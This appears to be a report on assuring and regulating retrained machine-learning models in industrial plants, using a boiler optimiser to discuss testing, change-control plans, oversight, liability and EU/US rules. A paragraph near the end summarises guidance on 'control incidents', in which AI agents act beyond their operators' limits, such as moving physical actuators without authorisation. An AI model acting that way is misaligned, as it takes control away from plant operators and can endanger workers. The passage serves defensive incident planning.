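A few tests of the new system remove much of this doubt. In a similar example, where the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's probability of failure was below 0.001, the worst case for the new system starts at 0.11. It falls to 0.005 after ten demands without a failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000. More tests cannot bring it below 0.001 in this example, because the old system's record does not support a lower figure.

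Littlewood and colleagues also found that it is too optimistic to use the old system's estimated reliability as the starting belief for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. The improvement may only have turned very bad possible outcomes into moderately bad ones, and a moderately bad system is more likely to pass a series of tests than a very bad one.

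How much new testing the old evidence can replace depends on how confident we are that the change did not increase the danger. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as more winter driving is added. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. Old evidence would probably replace less testing for a retrained model, because confidence that the new model is no worse is harder to justify.

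*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recalls a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about failures during testing. After the fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start counting again.

Some changes preserve much more of the old safety evidence than others. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor. The combined system fails only in cases where the old system also failed, so adding the monitor can hardly make it less safe. Retraining gives no such assurance. If the optimiser gives the burner too little air at low load, the factory keeps more of its evidence by raising the guard's minimum airflow than by accepting a retrained model. Malomgré and Simoens propose, as a design principle,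 that many newly found failures should be handled with a small, reviewable change to the safety layer, without changing the model that proposes actions.

### Tests before release

Regression tests run a new version of the model on a fixed library of cases that earlier versions had to pass. For the boiler, the library should include cold starts, sudden load drops, a drifting oxygen probe and every past incident. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) covers selecting and ordering such tests for machines that receive remote updates, which matters when a full run takes too long. Passing shows that the new version handles those cases, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the cases were chosen for their difficulty rather than at random.

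Retraining also makes it easy to produce another candidate when one fails. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing and a supplier tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A supplier that limits itself to three attempts can keep the overall chance of passing a bad candidate at 5% by running about 37% more tests on each one.

Simulation can shorten the 340 years of testing. Butler and Finelli found that very long tests are feasible for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in testing. The optimiser is such a system, since it produces only 180 million setpoints in 3 million hours. A simulator that computes 1,000 boiler-minutes a second would process them in 50 hours. But the bound then applies to the simulated boiler. If the simulated burner never gets dirty, or frost occurs at the wrong frequency, 3 million simulated hours will not reveal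 the mistake.

The supplier can also connect a simulated boiler to the real air controller and burner protection logic. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, and it has to run at normal speed, so a week without failures can only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.018 per hour. The testing is useful for finding faults between components, such as an oxygen signal with the wrong scale, a sudden step when the new version takes over, or an installation that stops halfway.

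In shadow operation, the new version receives live readings and calculates setpoints, but the old version keeps control. Two weeks on the factory's boiler would give 20,160 pairs of setpoints to compare, based on that boiler's sensors and local weather. Engineers could see where the versions disagree and whether the new one calculates setpoints with a forbidden ratio, but not how the boiler would have responded to those setpoints. For example, if the new version calculates a lower air setpoint, the oxygen reading doesn't fall, because the old version is still setting the air. The new version may then keep lowering its setpoint, or appear steady when it would have oscillated if it had been in control.

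**Formal verification** covers every input in a range instead of a sample. Suppose that a very small network uses only the steam load x, scaled from 0 to 1, and calculates

extra air (%) = 14 + 6 × max(0, 1 − 2x) − 2 × max(0, 2x − 1)

Each "max" term lies between 0 and 1 at any load, which proves that the output always stays between 14 − 2 = 12% and 14 + 6 = 20%. Each such term can be on or off, so in a larger network the number of combinations to check can double with each added term. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 such terms. An optimiser with three inputs could be small enough for such a proof.

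Littlewood and Strigini's objection that proofs concern a formal description, not the product in the real world, still applies. A proof that the optimiser always requests at least 12% extra air doesn't show that a worn burner runs cleanly at 12%. A fixed limit on the output would also guarantee that minimum for every version, without a proof. Verification is more useful for properties that a limit can't enforce, such as version 8 never differing from version 7 by more than 2 percentage points on the same readings.

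### What a staged release can detect

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a formal method for staged release developed by Bishop and colleagues. The operator limits early exposure to what the current evidence supports, then extends it as the system accumulates safe operation. The calculation covers only a limited period ahead, so it needs much less evidence than a claim about the system's whole life.

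The boiler supplier can learn most from events that are less serious and more frequent than accidents, such as flame-outs. At 0.1 flame-outs a year per boiler, 300 boilers have about 2.5 a month. The bad version described earlier raised the rate to 0.5 a year, which would mean about 12.5 a month. A rule to stop after more than five flame-outs in a month would catch that version 98.5% of the time and would stop a good one in about one month out of 24. The supplier would not have to wait long or see an accident first, but it would have to count flame-outs at every site.

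A small trial would probably miss the problem. On 15 boilers over two weeks, even the bad version has only a 25% chance of causing a single flame-out. The supplier therefore has to keep counting flame-outs after the full release, and needs a fast way to withdraw the new version. Malomgré and Simoens propose a known upper limit on the time that a withdrawal takes to reach every site.

### Who has to approve a change

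Before a process plant makes a change, the US rule for highly hazardous chemicals requires it to consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The plant must also inform and train affected workers before start-up. These questions are sensible for a new model version too, although a plant can skip them if it treats a new parameter file as a "replacement in kind", which the rule exempts.

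Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley read this as a rule about identity, under which the changed system no longer counts as the one that was assessed.

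Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. The optimiser's parameters are fixed between updates, so it may not "continue to learn" in this sense. This probably makes little difference, because the general definition already excludes any change that the provider planned in the initial assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, rewrote another paragraph of Article 43 but not this one.

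A factory can also trigger the rule by retraining a high-risk optimiser itself or letting the optimiser control the gas flow. The factory could then become the provider and take over the provider's duties. In that case, the amendment obliges the original supplier to give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

Since the amendment, Article 43 no longer applies directly to AI in machines, so whether a change is a substantial modification depends on the Machinery Regulation's own, narrower definition. An unplanned change meets that definition only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also makes certain new protective measures necessary. A retrained optimiser on a gas-fired oven could increase the risk of carbon monoxide without meeting the definition.

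Unlike the process-safety rule, the Machinery Regulation requires version logging. Machines must be able to keep a record of interventions and of the safety software versions installed after sale, for five years after each upload. Safety systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. An authority can ask for these records to check compliance. But an optimiser that only saves gas may not count as "safety software", in which case the log could omit the file that determines the air-fuel ratio. The factory should log that file even if the regulation doesn't require it.

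### Change plans approved in advance

US medical-device regulation has the most developed approach to frequent model changes. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer includes the plan in its application for the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, their expected benefits and risks, and the methods for developing, testing and installing them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An earlier version, which Ferrario and Hatherley summarise, consisted of a list of expected changes and a protocol for carrying them out.

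No agency approves such plans for boiler optimisers. However, the supplier could include one in its technical documentation under the AI Act, and the factory could review the same plan once under its management-of-change process instead of reviewing every version from scratch.

The number of simulated tests in such a plan should follow from the risk target. Suppose the steam load drops sharply ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, and these drops may cause at most 0.1 flame-outs a year, half of what the factory can tolerate from all causes. The probability of a flame-out per drop must then be below 0.1 / 3,650, or about 0.000027. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 110,000 simulated drops without a flame-out, or 150,000 if the supplier may try three candidates. If each drop covers ten minutes of simulated time, the fast simulator would finish all 150,000 in 25 minutes.

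The draft below assumes that the factory has added a carbon monoxide trip and an independent guard whose minimum air flow follows the load:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New parameters from retraining, at most four times a year, with the same inputs, output and network structure |
| Changes that need a full review | New inputs, new data processing, control of the gas flow, any change to the guard |
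| Tests | Every case in the regression library; 150,000 random simulated load drops without a flame-out; one week with the real controllers attached |
| Attempts | Three candidates, then a review of why they failed |
| Largest permitted difference | For each combination of load and air temperature, 2 percentage points of extra air from the previous version and 4 from the first approved one |
| Release | Two weeks without control, two weeks in control of 15 boilers, then all sites; close monitoring again in the first frost |
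| Stop conditions | Any carbon monoxide trip; seven interventions by the guard at one site in a week; more than five flame-outs across 300 boilers in a month |
| After a stop | The fixed air curve takes over, and nobody reinstalls an older version until an engineer has checked it against the present boiler |
| Signatures | A supplier's engineer who did not train the model, for the tests; the factory's boiler engineer, for the installation |
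| Expiry | After one year, or when technicians replace the burner or the oxygen probe |

The limit of 4 points from the first approved version stops small changes from adding up to a large one. Without it, four permitted changes of 2 points each could move the boiler by 8 points in a year, even though no single change would look unusual.

### Whether a plan can cover a change that nobody designed

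Critics can argue that approving such a plan means approving models that do not exist yet and whose behavior is unknown. An engineer who plans to replace a valve knows what the new valve will do. "New parameters from retraining" describes only a procedure, which can produce versions that behave very differently. The plan's tests cover situations that someone anticipated, and a new version may make a dangerous error in one that nobody did.

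Supporters can reply that a plan only has to limit the effects of the new parameters, so nobody needs to predict the parameters themselves. A version that exceeds those limits falls outside the approval. Similarly, a factory accepts a valve because it meets the specification, not because anyone predicted its exact dimensions.

This reply depends on the limits, and some of them are much firmer than others. The guard and the carbon monoxide trip act on every setpoint and every burner, even in situations that nobody tested, while the tests and the permitted differences cover only the cases that somebody ran. The plan is reasonable for the optimiser because a bad version that passed every test would still be subject to the independent protection of the guard and the trip. The critics would be right about the boiler too if it lacked that protection.

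If a camera model replaces the flame detector, each version should have its own assessment before it controls the fuel valves, because no other safeguard backs it up. Test results are the only evidence that a version is safe, and the supplier would need thousands of new, realistic flame failures each time it retrained the model. A plan could still set the test method in advance.

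## Who oversees these models

Under the boiler's change plan, the factory's engineer must sign before each installation. This gives no protection if the supplier can install the new version without the signature. Four kinds of oversight could prevent an unsigned installation or deal with its consequences. The factory's staff watch the optimiser while it runs. Contracts let the factory set conditions for its suppliers. Independent assessors check equipment or documents, usually before sale or at fixed intervals. Public authorities make rules, inspect plants and punish breaches.

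### What each party can do about an update

For the boiler as installed, with no special terms in the contract, the powers are roughly these:

| Party | See what changed | Refuse the new version | Stop the optimiser | Bring back the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Version number only | No | Yes, by switching to a fixed air-fuel ratio | No, because it has no copy |
| Optimiser's supplier | Yes | Yes, by not releasing it | Yes, over the network | Yes |
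| Integrator that connected the optimiser to the boiler | Wiring and settings, during a site visit | No | Only on site | No |
| Cloud host | Stored files, but not what they do to a burner | No | No, but an outage stops new versions | No |
| Independent assessor | Whatever the client shows | Only before sale, by withholding a certificate | No | No |
| Public authority | Whatever it can demand in an investigation | By restricting sales | By ordering the factory to stop using it | No |

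The factory can stop the optimiser within seconds but has little other control over it. A cheap lock would give it more control by making the boiler's computer wait to install each new version until someone on site turned a key. The computer could also store the last approved version locally. Without such a lock, a contractual right to refuse updates is much weaker, because the factory would discover a breach only after the burner had started to behave differently.

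Someone on site whenever the optimiser is running also has to have the authority to switch it off. If only the energy manager has that authority and the optimiser goes wrong at three in the morning, nobody at the factory may stop it until the office opens.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed official advice on these questions is the guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It has four principles for owners of critical infrastructure:

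- Understand AI, including its risks, its development and the training that staff need.
- Consider whether AI suits the particular use in OT.
- Establish governance and testing.
- Build oversight and fail-safe mechanisms into the AI and the systems around it.

The agencies tell owners to demand explicit details of any AI in a product, including where its models are hosted. Some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, so a plant could acquire a learned model just by replacing an old controller. The contract should also state when AI features can be disabled and give the owner control over this. The agencies also prefer pushing data out of the plant, including through one-way transfers when readings go to business networks.

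They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. The boiler's historian would then show whether the optimiser or the night operator chose a setpoint, which could matter a great deal after an accident.

In the guidance, the agencies are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They write only that other AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, so the guidance does not settle whether a camera model may replace the boiler's flame detector.

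The agencies admit that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not OT. They recommend three standards documents from ETSI, the European telecommunications institute, all about protecting AI from attack. They omit ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety and AI, although it had been available for nearly two years.

A worked example shows how much the guidance leaves to the reader. An imaginary company wants AI to predict a generator's failures 30 days ahead. It sets numerical goals for the benefits, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but asks only that false alarms be "rare". It names only one risk, replacing equipment too early, and doesn't mention missed failures, which could injure someone.

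The guidance is also voluntary, as its disclaimer makes clear. It contains no test for deciding whether a model is safety-critical. It states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety but doesn't specify which humans. It calls for owners to agree on roles with the AI's manufacturer, the OT supplier and the integrator, but doesn't suggest how to divide the work if they disagree. Like TR 5469, it could still serve in court as evidence of what a careful company should have done.

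### Later American texts are also voluntary

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April 2026 that NIST would write a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies NIST's general AI risk framework to one field. This one is meant to help infrastructure companies choose risk-management practices and then state their requirements to suppliers in usable terms. That would help the food factory, which may not know what to ask its suppliers for.

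The note's examples fit OT well. One is an optimiser that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. Another is a plant monitor that detects when conditions have moved outside the range it was verified for. But the note only describes a plan, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026.

NIST is also revising its main guide to OT security. It released a draft of the fourth revision in September and took comments until 30 November. Its summary of the changes includes building automation, food and agriculture, and links between industrial devices and the cloud, but does not mention AI.

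The US Department of Energy published a cloud security profile for the energy sector on 1 December. According to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), the profile is voluntary and mentions the binding security rules for the power grid only once. A utility that wants to retrain a model in the cloud therefore has to work out for itself how the profile relates to those rules.

### Contracts along a chain of suppliers

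The factory may have no contract with the company that retrains its model. It might buy the boiler from a manufacturer whose integrator installs a software company's optimiser. The software company might rent computers from a cloud host. If the integrator promises the factory two weeks' notice of each update, the factory has little reason to rely on that promise unless the software company has made the same promise to the integrator.

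EU law will require part of this chain for high-risk systems. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer that sells the optimiser with the boiler under its own name counts as the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council kept this duty when they reworded the paragraph in July 2026. It covers suppliers of models, tools and services, but not most free and open-source components. The duty gives the boiler's manufacturer a legal reason to insist on the software company's test results, but doesn't give the factory a right to see them.

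Under the same article, a factory that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original supplier normally has to help it. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not make that change. A single sentence in the manual could therefore leave the factory responsible for the provider's duties without access to the supplier's knowledge of the system.

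Some dependencies can't be managed through any single contract. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recall their earlier warning that many essential systems rely on a handful of cloud companies, and say that several large outages have since shown the danger. A factory that buys its optimiser and its leak detector from different suppliers could still lose both in the same outage if those suppliers use the same cloud company.

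### Who answers for harm

The fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England is a useful precedent, although it involved no learned model. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank's level gauge had stuck. A separate switch should have stopped the filling, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The switch's supplier had not explained the padlock's purpose to the installer or the depot's operator.

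In 2010, courts convicted five companies, including the supplier of the switch and the contractor that installed and maintained it. Everyone who controlled part of the protection was legally responsible, but the three companies that ran the depot and its pipelines paid almost all of the fines. They paid between £300,000 and £3.6 million each, and the supplier and the contractor paid £1,000 each.

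Suppose version 8 of the optimiser misreads the oxygen probe, and carbon monoxide injures a boiler operator. The supplier wrote the faulty conversion, the integrator never recorded the probe's scale, and the factory ignored a complaint about headaches. As the employer, the factory has a duty to protect its workers, and EU law does not let it pass that duty to an outside expert. Inspectors would therefore probably begin with the factory.

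The injured operator may also have a claim against the supplier. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that it introduces after the sale through an update, or that it leaves in place by not supplying a necessary safety update. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies must then divide it among themselves. A cloud host that only rented out computers would probably not be liable under these rules.

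Victims of a learned model's error often cannot prove what went wrong, because the supplier has the evidence. Under the directive, courts can order the supplier to disclose it, and presume that the product was defective if the supplier refuses. This gives suppliers a good reason to keep records of each version, since a version may be hard to defend without them.

The factory gets much less from the directive, which excludes damage to property used only for business. It has to recover the cost of a ruined boiler or a lost day's production under its contracts, which often limit what suppliers pay. If the limit is one year's fee of €6,000 and a day without steam costs €40,000, the factory bears at least €34,000 of the loss. A supplier with such limited liability may be less careful about updates than the factory would like.

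### What independent assessors look at

Assessors already visit many boiler houses, but they mostly examine the protection system and the pressure vessel. In the UK, the owner of a steam boiler needs a written scheme of examination that a competent person has approved, and an examiner then checks the vessel and its protective devices at set intervals. A faulty safety valve would fail this examination, but the examiner would not check the optimiser, even if a new version blew out the flame five times as often as the old one.

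IEC 61511 also requires a functional safety assessment of a safety instrumented system (SIS), involving at least one senior person from outside the design team. The optimiser is outside the SIS too, but the assessor should still ask about it, because how reliable the shutdown must be depends on how often the optimiser puts out the flame.

The EU's AI Act will require outside assessment of some optimisers. Where pressure-equipment law requires an outside body to examine a boiler, that body will also have to check any high-risk AI in it against the Act's requirements, along with parts of the provider's quality management. Bodies with expertise in pressure equipment may know little about training data. Under the July amendment, they may assess AI for a transitional period if authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28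 January 2028.

According to the amendment's recital 43, biometric systems are currently the only high-risk AI systems under Annex III that need an outside assessment. Annex III also covers electricity, gas, water and heating, so the supplier of a model that protects a water network can itself declare that the model complies. If the model is also part of a regulated product, such as a boiler, the product's assessment procedure applies instead.

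### Binding rules and their enforcement

Most binding rules regulate the plant, the product or the accident, and only the AI Act is specifically about AI.

| Regime | What it requires for learned models | Who inspects | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Specific duties for high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | None for high-risk systems, because those duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
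| EU network security directive (NIS2) | The same security duties as for other software | National cyber authorities | In May 2025, the Commission issued formal warnings to 19 member states that had not fully adopted the directive |
| US power grid security standards (NERC CIP) | The same duties as for other software | NERC, the grid reliability body, and its regional partners | A $10 million penalty in 2019 for 127 violations |
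| US process-safety rule for chemicals | Nothing specific; its change procedure can apply | OSHA | About $21 million from BP after the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people |
| US nuclear rules | Nothing specific; changes that affect safety may need approval | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with inspectors based at each plant | No well-known case about a learned model |
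| UK workplace safety law | Nothing specific; the general duty covers AI | Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | The Buncefield convictions |
| UK nuclear licence conditions and security rules | Nothing specific; the site must control changes | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Sellafield fined £332,500 in 2024 for cybersecurity failings |

None of these penalties concerned a learned model. They show that the authorities can punish failures of maintenance, design or security, but not how they would treat a company that installed a bad set of parameters in good faith.

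**The AI Act gives the factory duties of its own.** The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. If the optimiser is high-risk, Article 26 requires the factory to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A night operator who is not allowed to switch the optimiser off lacks that authority. Where the factory controls the input data, it must also make sure that they are relevant and representative, so a badly calibrated oxygen probe would be its responsibility.

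The factory must also monitor the optimiser. If a risk appears, it must inform the others concerned and suspend the optimiser's use, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

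The European Commission's *Article 26* also bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU database. This rule fits infrastructure badly because the Act puts infrastructure systems in national registers instead. A city waterworks that took the wording literally could find no entry in the EU database and conclude that it may not use a legal model.

Very little of this applies yet. The AI literacy duty already applies, but the July amendment softened it. The factory must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

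**European cybersecurity law covers more plants than the AI Act's infrastructure list does.** NIS2 includes medium-sized and larger industrial food producers, so the food factory probably has to manage its suppliers' security risks even though the AI Act does not treat it as infrastructure. Its managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for breaches.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products containing software, could help the factory more than any of the AI rules. From December 2027, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. They must also let users postpone security updates and opt out of automatic ones. The factory could then install a patch without accepting new model parameters in the same package. The regulation does not specify whether retrained parameters count as a new function, but a version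 that changes the air-fuel ratio and fixes no vulnerability can hardly be a security update. High-risk AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the two overlap.

American rules vary greatly between sectors. The grid standards require utilities to record the software on their more important control computers, authorise changes to it, and be able to detect and cut off a supplier's remote session. The required record includes operating systems, application software and security patches, but the standards do not name model parameters. A utility could therefore document the program that runs a model but overlook the file that determines the model's output.

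The NRC's long-standing rule on plant changes avoids this problem because its test depends on consequences. A plant needs prior approval for any change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident covered by its safety analysis, whether the change is to a pump, a line of code or a parameter file. An optimiser version that made flame-outs five times as frequent would clearly need attention under such a test, but the plant would have to know about the increase before installing that version.

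Chemical plants are regulated less closely for security than for safety. The process-safety rule still applies to them, but Congress let the federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical sites against attack lapse in July 2023.

**British regulators rely on general duties.** The HSE has said that workplace safety law applies to AI and that it expects employers to assess the risks, including those from cyberattacks, and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. Nuclear sites must grade each modification by its importance to safety, and the ONR can require sites to get its approval before making the most important ones. In 2024, the ONR published joint principles on AI with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. The principles are advice and do not replace the binding licence conditions.

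### Incident reporting misses the early warnings

Several reporting duties could apply to an accident with the optimiser, but they ask different parties to report different things:

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
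| NIS2 | The plant | A security incident that severely disrupts its services or causes others considerable damage | 24 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | The product's manufacturer | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
| US Chemical Safety Board rule | The plant | An accidental release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage | 8 hours |

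If the optimiser caused a fatal explosion, the authorities would hear about it quickly. But none of these duties would require anyone to report the flame-outs that came before it, because the burner protection system would shut off the fuel each time and nobody would be hurt. This would be true even if the bad version raised the number of flame-outs across 300 boilers from 30 a year to 150.

The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after sale. A provider that counted flame-outs would notice the increase, but it would keep the figures to itself unless an authority asked for them. Legislators dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Adding a count of demands on protection systems to that template would be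 a simple improvement.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines a new kind of incident, the control incident, for what the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents, which combine a generative model with software that lets it act. A control incident occurs when such an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set, such as moving physical actuators without authorization. The document also defines near-misses, which the reporting laws above mostly do not cover.

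Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Organisations should give agents only the access they need, be able to shut them down quickly, and check the containment before letting them resume. They should notify the government and affected parties. They should also avoid testing their defences with AI agents where an agent that exceeded its task could harm critical systems, which rules out such tests at most live plants.

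The practices are voluntary and mainly meant for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The boiler's optimiser would not meet the definition even if its operation poisoned someone, because it would have done what its operator installed it to do without breaking any limit. An AI agent that a maintenance contractor connected to the boiler's controls would fit the definition much better.

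In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on incidents, including malfunctions and attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining work.

### AI-specific rules or existing duties

Supporters of existing duties argue that carbon monoxide is equally poisonous whether a learned model or a badly tuned conventional controller caused it. A general duty to keep workers safe covers both without having to define AI or a safety component. The AI Act can treat the same optimiser as high-risk on a boiler but not on a baking oven, whereas British workplace law requires the employer to control the carbon monoxide in both cases. The Buncefield courts convicted the supplier of a switch without needing a special law on switches. An inspector who knows boilers is also more likely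 to spot a missing carbon monoxide trip than one who knows only software.

The European Parliament and Council make the opposing case in recital 37 of the July amendment. AI has particular risks, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency, which product laws written for other technology do not address. The lack of transparency is probably the most important of these risks for learned models in plants. A general duty works well if the company that bears it can find out about the danger. A factory can examine a valve but not training data that only its supplier holds. If prosecuted, it may have a fair defence that no reasonable precaution would have revealed a flaw.

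Timing is another reason for some new rules. General duties tend to produce convictions after an accident, and the Buncefield verdicts came more than four years after the explosion, long enough for a supplier to have released 50 monthly versions. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present to that period and argue that protective measures will become difficult and very expensive to add once infrastructure depends on AI. This is plausible for a plant that replaces its conventional controllers with learned ones, but much less so for the boiler, because the factory can still switch the optimiser off.

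Part of the industry supports some regulation. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. These include stronger requirements for products to be secure by design and more money for underfunded operators, as the website The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. But the coalition is mainly concerned with attackers who use AI against plants, so its proposals would do little about a supplier's honest mistake in retraining a model.

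The two approaches are easier to reconcile than they appear, because they can apply to different parties. The company running the plant should keep the general duty for the outcome, since only it knows who works near the boiler and whether the flue is clear. The supplier should have specific duties to disclose what that company can't find out itself, such as the range of the training data, known failures and changes in each version. European legislators have taken a step in this direction by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. Those laws can then apply in place of the Act's requirements without reducing protection.

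Some of the most useful rules for suppliers need not mention AI. The CrowdStrike outage came from a file of detection rules, not a learned model, but a factory would want advance notice of either kind of update, a chance to postpone it and a way to reverse it. A law covering any remote change to a physical process would apply to both, and suppliers could not avoid it by arguing that their optimiser is not AI. The law would still need an AI-specific requirement to disclose training data, because ordinary software has none.
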